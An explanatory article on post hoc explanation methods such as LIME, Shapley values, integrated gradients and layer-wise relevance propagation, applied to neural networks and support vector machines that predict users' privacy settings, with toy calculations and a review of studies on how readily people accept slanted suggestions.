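# Post hoc explanations of neural networks and support vector machines for people choosing privacy settings

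## What is a post hoc explanation, and why would a privacy tool need one?

A person who signs up for an online service may have to decide which kinds of personal data the service can use, and for which purposes. *Explainable Machine Learning for Default Privacy Setting Prediction* (Löbner, Tesfay and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey that combines 16 kinds of data with 5 purposes, which makes 80 decisions. Few people will make 80 decisions carefully, so some privacy tools ask a few questions and predict the rest. In the design the paper starts from, the person answers 5 questions and the tool fills in the other 75. A model that predicts settings this way is a *setting predictor*.

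The person then has 75 suggestions and no reasons for them. The models behind such tools are often neural networks or support vector machines, which are usually *black boxes*: a person cannot work out how they reach an output, even by looking at all their parameters (the numbers set during training). A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. It might list the answers that most affected the suggestion, state a simple rule, or name a different answer that would have reversed the suggestion. Much of the research on such procedures concerns lending, medicine and criminal justice. In 2021, Löbner and colleagues knew of no earlier work on explaining models that predict privacy settings.

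One reason to explain these suggestions is that people can't easily check them. Somebody who knew all 80 preferences and had time to enter them would not need the tool. Löbner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people accepted suggestions from models slanted towards sharing or secrecy about as often as those from an unslanted model. They call for explanations because a service that wanted more data could exploit this. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) discusses a tool that rates privacy policies with a language model, but its concern also applies here. Sensitive data is at stake, and people should rely on a tool to an appropriate degree instead of trusting it blindly. European data-protection law provides another argument for explanations, though lawyers dispute how much it requires. None of this shows that explanations work,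 since people may accept a slanted suggestion just as readily when it comes with a reason.

### How the models reach a suggestion

A setting predictor is typically a *classifier*, a model that assigns each case to one of a few classes. Here the case is a person's answers, written as numbers, and the classes might be "allow sharing" and "don't allow". Many classifiers compute a score and pick the class based on whether the score is above or below a threshold. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its outputs match as closely as possible the choices of people who have already filled in every setting.

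A *neural network* computes its score in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trains a network to predict medical insurance costs, with 32 units in one layer, 16 in the next and a single output. With five privacy answers as input, a network of that shape would have 737 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

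A *support vector machine* (SVM) works by comparison. Training selects some of the training cases, the *support vectors*, and gives each a weight. To score a new case, the model measures how similar it is to every support vector. Similarity to people who allowed sharing counts in favour of "allow", and similarity to people who refused counts against. With the most common measure of similarity, the radial basis function kernel, the score is

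f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ exp(−g‖x − sᵢ‖²) + b

In this formula, x is the new case, sᵢ is a support vector, aᵢ is its positive weight, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its class. The term ‖x − sᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two cases, found by squaring the difference on each answer and adding up the squares. The exponential turns distance into similarity, which is 1 for identical cases and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. The constant g sets how fast it shrinks, so with a large g only close neighbours have much influence. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount, and the sign of the total gives the class. According to *Support Vector Machines*, a documentation page for the popular software library scikit-learn, training cases that lie safely on their own side of the boundary get a weight of zero. In many applications, this removes most of the training data from the sum.

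### A toy support vector machine

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose a tool asks two questions, and the answers run from 0 (never share) to 1 (happy to share). The answer x₁ concerns cookies for behaviour analysis, and x₂ concerns location for recommendations. From these the tool suggests whether to allow sharing in one further setting. The model has two support vectors: a person at (1, 1), who was happy to share both and allowed sharing, and a person at (0, 0), who would share neither and refused. Both weights are 1, g is 1 and b is −0.1, so

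f(x) = exp(−‖x − (1,1)‖²) − exp(−‖x‖²) − 0.1

A positive score means "allow sharing". The −0.1 tilts the model slightly towards refusal, so someone equally far from both support vectors scores −0.1 and gets "don't allow".

A user who is willing to share cookies but only somewhat willing to share location is at (1, 0.5). The squared distance to (1, 1) is 0.25, which gives a similarity of 0.779. The squared distance to (0, 0) is 1.25, which gives 0.287. The score is 0.779 − 0.287 − 0.1 = 0.392, so the tool suggests "allow".

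### Why the parameters do not give the reason

The toy SVM is transparent in a strict sense. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes this sense as requiring that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Anyone with a calculator can do that with the toy SVM. But a real SVM may have hundreds or thousands of support vectors, and a tool with the design above would need 75 such models, one for each setting it predicts.

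Even a small model can be hard to interpret. Lipton also describes a notion of interpretability that requires every input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning, and the toy model does poorly by this standard. A user might ask how much the location answer matters, but no parameter holds that number, because the effect depends on the cookies answer. Raising the location answer from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.492 to the score of someone who answered 1 on cookies, but only 0.372 for someone who answered 0. In a plain weighted sum, the same change would have the same effect for everyone, and the user could calculate it from the weight.

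In *Interpretable Kernels*, Groenen and Greenacre (2025) regard this loss of meaning in terms of the original inputs as a major drawback of kernel methods. When a dataset has at least as many inputs as people, they can generally rewrite the kernel solution as an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs with exactly the same predictions. When it has fewer, the weighted sum only approximates the kernel solution. Setting predictors fall into this second group because they have far fewer inputs than people. For example, the SVMs that Löbner and colleagues review learn from five answers from each of 9,000 people.

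Neural networks are hard to interpret for a different reason. Their weights attach to internal units, and single units often respond to several unrelated kinds of feature, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recounts. Examining a network unit by unit therefore does not yield a list of recognisable concepts, such as a dislike of tracking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the field has moved on to patterns spread over many units. Most of this work deals with image and language models. In a network with only fifty units, each unit might match a concept more closely, though nothing in the training ensures this.

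Whether a model is a "black box" depends more on the particular model than on its family. Lipton points out that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts models that a company keeps secret as black boxes. Publishing a secret model would make it available for inspection, but it would not help a user understand why an SVM with a thousand support vectors output "allow".

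### Post hoc or interpretable, local or global

A person can follow an *interpretable model* directly. A small decision tree is the standard example, and Löbner and colleagues built one for privacy settings. For Rudin, the main advantage of such models is that they provide their own explanations, which necessarily match what they compute. A post hoc explanation has no such guarantee. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) describes it as an approximation of a system's outputs, made afterwards by a mechanism with no formal connection to that system. But as Lipton notes, it lets the developer keep an opaque model and whatever accuracy it brings.

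Rudin goes further and argues that post hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, and nobody would need the original. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) uses the same reasoning in its definition of the field. The argument is sound for an explanation that stands in for the whole model, but it doesn't apply to a statement about a single decision. For example, "With a location answer of 0, the tool would not have suggested sharing" is clearly not a replacement for the toy SVM, but it is exactly true for the user at (1, 0.5), since the score there would be −0.1.

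That sentence is a *local* explanation, which accounts for one output. A *global* explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for instance "the tool suggests sharing to people who are fairly relaxed about both cookies and location". Local explanations are easier to get right but also easier to apply too widely. A user who learns that the location answer added 0.492 to the score may wrongly assume that it works this way for everyone. Some procedures for producing explanations depend on the internals of one type of model, while others need only inputs and outputs. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) calls these *model-specific* and *model-agnostic*. A model-agnostic procedure can explain both a neural network and an SVM.

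### Faithfulness and fidelity

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. *Fidelity* is a narrower measure, the share of cases in which a *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to imitate a black box, gives the same output as the black box. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) observe in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, but there is a good reason to distinguish them.

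Suppose a tester tries the toy SVM only on people who gave the same answer to both questions, in steps of 0.25. The rule "allow if the cookie answer is above 0.5" agrees with the SVM every time, so its fidelity on these cases is 100 per cent. But the rule leaves out location, while the SVM's formula treats the two answers alike. For a person at (1, 0), the rule gives "allow" and the SVM gives "don't allow". Rudin describes a more serious case, in which a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but a surrogate could match its output by using race.

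Faithfulness is also harder to measure. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and checks whether the model's score stays high. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the score falls. If two answers carry the same information, an explanation that names only one of them will do well on the first test but badly on the second, because the remaining answer keeps the score high. Shanklin and colleagues prove that tests like these can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the tests are based on different interpretations of what an explanation implies about the model, so calling an explanation "faithful" means little without specifying the test.

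### What a user might want from an explanation

An explanation in a privacy tool can show how the model works, help the user judge whether a particular suggestion is right, or show how to change it. An explanation that does one of these well doesn't necessarily do the others well.

The two similarities in the toy example would show quite well how the model works. From them, the user at (1, 0.5) can see that their answers are closer to those of someone who shares freely (0.779) than to those of someone who never shares (0.287). Researchers often test this kind of understanding by *forward simulation*, in which people predict the model's output for new cases and researchers measure how accurate they are.

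Whether the suggestion is right depends on the user as much as on the model. Suppose this user gave cookies a 1 only because their browser deletes all cookies every evening. That answer is then weak evidence of their attitude to tracking, and a suggestion based on it may be quite wrong for them. An explanation that points to the cookie answer gives them a chance to notice the problem. Without the explanation, the likely result is *overreliance*, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

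An explanation can be faithful to a model without showing that the model is correct. Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to the insurance network and measured agreement with R², on which 1 is a perfect match. The surrogate matched the network's predictions closely (0.92), but it predicted the actual insurance costs less well (0.67) than the network itself (0.87) or an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data (0.78). In a privacy tool, the counterpart of the actual cost is what the user really wants, and agreement between the explanation and the model doesn't show whether the model has predicted that correctly.

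These three jobs resemble a well-known list in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which says explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what would have to change for a better result. Contesting fits a privacy tool least. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang, 2026) defines it in terms of having enough information to demand that somebody revoke a decision. While a refused loan applicant has to persuade a lender, the user of a setting predictor can judge the suggestion and change the setting themselves if they realise they should.

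A *counterfactual* is a changed input for which the model would decide differently. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. That counterfactual also serves as advice to earn more, but it would be odd to advise people to change their privacy preferences to get a different prediction. In a privacy tool, a counterfactual can instead help users notice an answer that misstated their preference. Correcting that answer changes the input to all 75 predictions, because they all use the same five answers, whereas overriding one bad suggestion by hand leaves the other 74 unchanged.

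## What do people do with privacy suggestions that come without explanation?

*Personalised Privacy by Default Preferences* (Nakamura, Kiyomoto and colleagues, 2016) proposed a tool that would ask people a few questions when they register with a new service and use the answers to choose their default settings. The design with five questions and 75 predictions grew out of this work. Some of the same researchers later gave people the predictions without reasons, deliberately slanted some of them, and counted how many predictions people left unchanged.

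### Two predictors trained on one survey

The training data come from a web survey of 10,000 people in Japan, spread evenly across age groups and genders. For each of the 80 combinations of data type and purpose, respondents rated their willingness to share from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Löbner and colleagues used the same data and describe two predictors that Nakamura's group built from them.

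One predictor uses a separate SVM for each setting. It first merges the six ratings into low (1 or 2), medium (3 or 4) and high (5 or 6) willingness. It then takes five of the 80 questions at random as input and trains the SVMs on the answers of 9,000 respondents. The researchers tested the predictor on the other 1,000 respondents by counting how many of the 75 predicted levels matched the real answers. They repeated this with 15 random sets of questions and averaged the results.

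The other predictor needs only one SVM. It starts with k-means clustering, which sorts respondents into a chosen number of groups so that each person's answers are close to their group's average. The SVM learns to place a new person in one of these groups from five answers, and the tool fills in the other 75 settings with the group's averages, so two people in the same group get the same suggestions even if their five answers differ. Löbner and colleagues based their decision tree on this version because it has two parts to explain instead of 75.

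In *Discussion on Improvement of a Machine Learning Approach*, Nakamura, Kiyomoto and colleagues trained separate predictors for different genders, age groups and types of phone, but accuracy did not improve. It did improve when they split the training data by patterns of answers. An explanation such as "people your age usually refuse this" would therefore have little support, at least in this survey.

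### What an accuracy of 85 per cent is worth

The two predictors reach accuracies of 82 and 85 per cent on the three-level scale. A program that asked no questions and always output "low" would be right about 69.5 per cent of the time, because most people in the survey did not want to share most things. Of all the answers, 39.69 per cent were a 1 and 29.85 per cent were a 2.

For one person with 75 settings to fill in, always guessing "low" gets about 23 wrong. The predictors, which use five of the person's answers, get about 11 to 14 wrong, so they remove between two fifths and half of the errors. This improvement is useful but much smaller than the 85 per cent figure suggests. The true gain may be smaller still, because a program could instead guess the most common level for each question, which would do at least as well as always guessing "low" without asking the user anything.

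The average also doesn't show which answers are predicted wrongly. Only 3.76 per cent of the answers were a 5 or a 6, meaning that somebody was keen to share, so a predictor could get all of these wrong and still score 85 per cent. On the original six-point scale, Löbner and colleagues' own tree-based model predicted 68.87 per cent of answers correctly overall, but only 51.66 per cent for the group most willing to share. People with unusual preferences get more bad suggestions, so they have more reason to check them.

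Always making the same guess would probably work less well where preferences depend more on the situation. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and colleagues, who asked 203 US adults which permissions they would give a hypothetical future AI assistant. The same person would often let one app access their location but refuse another, and nearly everyone agreed on only a few requests. Five general answers may not be enough to predict such choices.

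### The experiment with slanted suggestions

*The Effects of Nudging a Privacy Setting Suggestion Algorithm's Outputs* (Nakamura, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment on slanted suggestions that Löbner and colleagues describe. In March and April 2018, 552 participants each answered the five questions, received the 75 suggestions and changed any that differed from their own opinion.

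The participants were in four groups. One got the predictions of the original SVM-based model, and another got random suggestions. For the other two, the researchers moved the model's predictions, towards privacy for one group and towards openness for the other. Nakamura, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this a "parallel shift" in *Effect of Parallel Shift for User Acceptability in Privacy Setting Prediction*, an earlier technical report on the same four kinds of model. The acceptance rate was the share of the 75 suggestions that a participant left unchanged.

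Nakamura and colleagues found that people readily accepted suggestions, even random ones, although they accepted random suggestions less often than slanted ones. According to Löbner and colleagues, neither slant made a statistically significant difference to acceptance. Most participants also viewed this kind of system favourably in a survey afterwards.

If the random model chose evenly among three levels, one suggestion in three would match a participant's preference by chance, whatever that preference was. Any acceptance rate well above a third would mean that people kept suggestions they would not have chosen themselves. But they did not accept all suggestions equally. A random list recommends generous sharing for about a third of the settings, and it may recommend opposite things for two nearly identical questions, so some of the suggestions probably looked wrong to people.

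A slanted list has no such contradictions, though a slant towards openness is easier to spot than one towards privacy. If the researchers shifted predictions by one level on the three-level scale, the privacy-biased model can hardly have differed from the original, because most predictions were already at the lowest level, so similar acceptance would be unsurprising. The same shift towards openness would change nearly every suggestion. Because the original model was 85 per cent accurate, at most about a fifth of the shifted suggestions could be right, fewer than with the random model. Yet people accepted slanted suggestions more readily than random ones. This would be less alarming if the shift was one point on the six-point scale, since someone who strongly disagrees with sharing may not bother to correct a suggestion of "disagree".

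The experiment supports Löbner and colleagues' worry about manipulation, but a difference that is not statistically significant can still be real. Each group had 138 people on average. If individual acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, an experiment of this size would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 8 points between two groups, and would often miss a smaller one.

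### What acceptance can show about preference

Keeping a suggestion takes no effort, unlike changing it. A person may keep one because it matches what they want, they do not care much about that setting, they are tired after checking forty others, or they assume the system knows best. The acceptance rate does not distinguish between these reasons.

Consent notices on websites show how much effort matters. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study, found that more visitors accepted cookies when the notice nudged them to. When visitors had to opt in to each purpose, fewer than 0.1 per cent allowed cookies for all of them. Neither result is a clean measure of preference, since the nudge influenced the first and ticking every box takes effort. *The Default Effect and Trust in the Choice Architect in Privacy Consent* (Hirata and Ueichi, 2026) suggests that people may also be more likely to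 follow a default on data sharing if they trust whoever set it. If so, a popular company could slant its suggestions with less risk than an unknown one.

Evidence from people's own phones is somewhat more favourable to suggestions. *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) tested an assistant for app permissions with 72 Android users, who adopted 78.7 per cent of its recommendations. Daily messages then prompted the users to review their settings, which gave anyone who had clicked "accept" just to get rid of a dialogue plenty of chances to reconsider. The users engaged with these messages but changed only 5.1 per cent of the settings they had adopted on the assistant's advice.

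*To Deny, or Not to Deny* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016), an earlier draft with a smaller evaluation, explains how the assistant works. The researchers collected permission settings from 84 Android users and clustered them into profiles, based on the type of app, the permission and its likely purpose. The assistant asks a new user a few questions about the apps on their phone, matches them to a profile and recommends settings accordingly. Compared with a control group, people who used the assistant ended up with stricter settings and felt more comfortable with them.

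Comfort is a better measure than acceptance, but it still doesn't establish that each recommendation was right. The training data may also include defaults that users never chose. Users in the first study allowed 81 per cent of permissions, on a system that allows permissions unless somebody intervenes. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by leaving out apps that people had never opened, unless they had explicitly chosen a setting, and by prompting users to review their permissions before the data collection ended. Without such precautions, a predictor can be trained on defaults as if they were choices, and then recommend them to new users as personalised settings. When those users accept, the recommendations appear to be correct.

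Neither version of the study compares the assistant with random or impersonal recommendations, so it isn't clear how much of the 78.7 per cent comes from a good match. *Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (2014) compares a personalised tool called MyPrivacy with a version that recommended the most popular settings. Among people who tried MyPrivacy, 59 per cent said they were likely to apply its recommendations, compared with 47 per cent for the other version. Personalisation made a difference, but most of the willingness was there without it. These figures also measure stated intentions, which commit people to even less than leaving a suggestion unchanged does.

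### When people decide first

Researchers can better judge whether accepting a suggestion reflects a person's preference if they know what that person would have chosen unaided. For *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025), Groschupp, Lain and colleagues asked 307 smartphone users to describe their privacy preferences in a short text and then decide whether various apps should get access to things like contacts or location. The language model GPT-4o decided the same cases based on each person's text. Participants then saw up to eight of the model's decisions and said whether they agreed.

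In 611 cases, the model's decision was the opposite of what the participant had chosen minutes before. Participants still agreed with the model in 48.6 per cent of these cases, disagreed in 42.1 per cent, and were unsure in the rest. In an experiment that recorded only acceptance, this agreement would have counted as evidence that the model had predicted their choices well.

Some of these people may have learned something. When they came to agree with the model, the most common reason was that it had accounted for details of the app, which they may have overlooked. Others may have deferred to the model. The study can't distinguish learning from deference because every group saw a justification with each decision.

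Participants who had allowed access agreed with a model that denied it in 59.8 per cent of cases, while those who had denied access agreed with a model that allowed it in only 27.3 per cent. This looks more encouraging than the experiment with slanted suggestions because people resisted pressure to allow more access, but they had already committed to an answer and had eight decisions to review instead of 75. A setting predictor is meant to spare people that first decision, so its users would normally have no earlier answer to defend.

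The study also shows that accepting every suggestion could turn out badly for some people. The personalised model matched the median participant's own decisions 72 per cent of the time, but individual matches ranged from 22 to 100 per cent. Somebody at the bottom of that range would do better to reverse every suggestion than to accept them all, but could not know this without further information.

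### What an explanation would have to add

People already accept most suggestions that come without a reason, so an explanation that only raised acceptance would achieve little, and it would do harm when the suggestion was bad. Making people more suspicious of every suggestion isn't much better. If 75 suggestions are 85 per cent accurate, about 11 are wrong. A user who reconsiders 15 at random will find about two of the wrong ones, and the other 13 or so will have been fine. A useful explanation has to give people a reason to reject bad suggestions that doesn't apply equally to good ones.

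A good way to test this would be to repeat the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues with its four groups, show explanations to half of each group, and compare how often each half accepts the suggestions. If the explanations help, people would accept fewer of the random and openness-biased suggestions but about as many of the original ones.

Explanations of the openness-biased model might well fail that test, even if they were accurate. In the toy SVM from the previous section, a user at (0.5, 0.5), equally far from both support vectors, gets "don't allow" only because the constant b is −0.1. A provider that wanted more data could raise b to 0.1, and the same user would get "allow". Each answer's influence would stay the same (raising the location answer from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.492 to this user's score in both versions), so a list of the most influential answers would not change. The user would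 instead need to learn that the tool now suggests sharing to people whose answers point equally in both directions.

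## How do feature attributions explain a neural network or a support vector machine?

A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to one output, as in a list of the answers that most influenced a suggestion. In a weighted sum, each contribution is the input times its weight. Neural networks and SVMs with a radial basis function kernel have no single weight per input that gives its contribution, so some attribution procedures change the inputs and record what happens to the output. Others use the slope of the model's score or trace the score back through the model's internal calculations.

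Two procedures can disagree about the same suggestion without either containing a mistake. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means to leave an input out, or which reference input, called a *baseline*, to measure contributions against. In a privacy tool, the baseline could be the answers of a typical user or of someone who refuses everything, and the contribution of a location answer will usually differ between the two.

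### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME fits a surrogate to the black box near a single case. The surrogate is a weighted sum of a few inputs, and its weights are the attribution. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text.
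2. Run the black box on every copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Pick a small number of inputs, K, and fit a weighted sum of them to the recorded outputs, so that close copies count most.

In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the black box, x is the case, and G is the set of candidate surrogates g. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ marks each feature as 1 if the copy keeps it and 0 if it doesn't. The first term, L, adds up the squared differences between the surrogate and the black box. The closeness weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The second term, Ω, penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues rule out surrogates with more than K inputs by making Ω infinite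 for them. Finding the best K inputs exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then refits the remaining weights by ordinary least squares.

The running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the black box, but not on the size of the training data. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining a prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. Models that predict privacy settings are small, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

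In one of the paper's examples, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel was trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. LIME showed that its output for one post depended on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the dataset that the accuracy figure did not reveal. An attribution could expose a similar problem in a model that predicts privacy settings.

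Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models that people can already read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews and limited them to at most ten words per review, so the words that mattered were known. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of these words on average. The decision tree is a harder test than the logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum much like LIME's own surrogate. Nobody can run the same test on an SVM with a curved boundary, because there is no list of the inputs that mattered.

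Privacy answers are ratings, so a tool would have to alter them instead of deleting them, for example by drawing new ratings close to the old ones. If the neighbourhood is very narrow and the model's score is smooth, the surrogate's weights approach the slopes of the score at the user's own answers, while in a wider neighbourhood they average over larger changes. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no sparse weighted sum that fits when the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. The tool can still use the altered copies to measure the fit and warn the user when it is poor.

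### Shapley values: a fair division of the score

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's payoff among its players. In an attribution, the inputs are the players and the model's score is the payoff. Imagine that the inputs join one at a time, and that each gets credit for the change in score when it joins. The credit may depend on who has joined already, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

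φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include input i. Such a set is called a *coalition*, and |S| is its size. v(S) is the model's score when only the inputs in S are present, so the second bracket is what input i adds to coalition S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the n inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

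Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the best-known argument for using this formula. They consider attributions that add up, and ask for three properties:

- *Local accuracy* means that the contributions, plus a starting value, sum to the model's output.
- *Missingness* means that an absent input gets no credit.
- *Consistency* concerns two versions of a model. If an input adds at least as much in the new version as in the old one, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall.

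Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three. But the proof assumes that v is already defined, and a trained model has no built-in rule for running on only two answers out of five, so someone has to decide how to handle the missing three.

Sarpong and Commey describe three common ways for a tool to fill in the missing answers. It can use the answers of one baseline person. It can use the answers of many people from the data and average the resulting scores. Or it can average only over people who gave the same answers to the questions in S. The last two methods give the same scores only if the inputs are statistically independent. Privacy answers cannot be independent, because a setting predictor works only if one answer carries information about others. The Shapley value of the location answer therefore depends on the method, and a tool that shows it should specify how it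 filled in the missing answers.

### KernelSHAP and the cost of exact computation

Each input is either in or out of a coalition, so the number of coalitions doubles with each extra input. Five inputs give 2⁵ = 32 coalitions, and 20 give about a million. A predictor that took 79 settings as input and predicted the 80th would have about 6 × 10²³. Sarpong and Commey regard exact computation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, unless the model's structure allows a shortcut.

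Lundberg and Lee's answer is KernelSHAP, which estimates the values from a sample of coalitions. For each sampled coalition, it keeps the user's answers to the questions in the coalition, fills in the rest from background data and runs the model. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, much as LIME does. The difference is in the weights. LIME's closeness weights are a rule of thumb, whereas KernelSHAP gives a coalition S the weight

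π(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With five answers, a coalition of one or four answers gets a weight of 0.2, and a coalition of two or three gets 0.067. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both ends. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights, a regression over all coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values. Over a sample, it gives an approximation.

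The approximation's accuracy depends heavily on the number of inputs. Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods*, measured this on support vector regressions, which are SVMs that predict a number instead of a class. They compared exact Shapley values with estimates from a regression like KernelSHAP's, using the same rule for missing inputs in both, and summed the relative errors of all inputs. With 10 inputs, the total error fell to about 0.005 with 200 sampled coalitions. With 50 inputs, it was above 9 with 200 samples, was still above 1 with 10,000, and approached 0.05 only with 100,000.

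Shapley values can be computed exactly, without sampling, for a setting predictor that uses five questions. With one baseline person, computing them for all 75 SVMs takes 75 × 32 = 2,400 model runs, fewer than the 5,000 that LIME used for a single explanation in the timing above. Averaging over 100 background people raises this to 240,000, which is still manageable for small models. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but this becomes a problem only for predictors that use many more inputs, such as a person's permission settings across all their apps.

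Another way to avoid the extra computation is to build the attribution into the model. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) train a network that outputs a Shapley value for every input and adds these values to get its prediction. In tests on 25 public datasets, one version predicted about as well as leading methods for tabular data. Because the attribution is not post hoc, a developer can use this method when building a new predictor but not to explain an existing model.

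### Gradients and integrated gradients

The *gradient* of a model's score is a set of slopes, one per input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Neural networks are trained with gradients, so the software to compute them already exists, and one backward pass through the network gives all the slopes. Gradient methods also work on an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, because its score is smooth.

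Slopes can miss an input that clearly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model has a single input, x, and its output rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient multiplied by the input, a common variant. Yet changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

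Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, collects the slopes along the whole straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The integral is the average slope along the line between them, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the input has moved. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. The distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the difference between the output at x = 2 and the output at the baseline.

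The contributions always add up to this difference because the slopes along the line account for every change in the score between its two ends. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues report using between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

Shapley values with a single baseline add up to the same difference as integrated gradients but can divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and a case at (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give the first input all the credit because it is always the smaller one on the straight line between the two points. The Shapley value gives each input half because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one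 result over the other is somewhat subjective.

A practical objection to Shapley values is that calculating them requires running the model on mixtures of the baseline and the case. Some of these mixtures may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary. With privacy answers, for example, a mixture might describe somebody who allows everything about location and nothing else. Integrated gradients avoid such mixtures, but the points they use on the straight line between the baseline and the case can also be unrealistic.

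### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts from the output of a network and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it for image classifiers, both neural networks and SVMs. The "relevance" of the output unit is the model's score. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

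Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here Rₖ is the relevance of unit k, aᵢ is the output of unit i in the previous layer, and wᵢₖ is the weight on the connection between them. The sum covers all the units that feed into k. A unit's relevance is the total it receives from the layer above.

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.6 and two units feed into it, with contributions of 2 and 1. Each receives the 0.6 multiplied by its contribution and divided by the sum of the contributions, which gives 0.4 and 0.2. If the contributions are 3 and −1 instead, they receive 0.9 and −0.3, so a unit that reduced the sum gets negative relevance. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the shares become very large, so a common variant adds a small constant to the sum.

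Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a model's score back to its inputs without adding or losing relevance, so the inputs' relevances should add up to the score. Bach and colleagues show that an explanation can satisfy this conservation rule and still be poor. For example, splitting the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution satisfies the rule, but it gives every input the same sign as the score, even inputs that pushed the score the other way. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can meet, so a full description of an LRP explanation also has to specify which rule was used.

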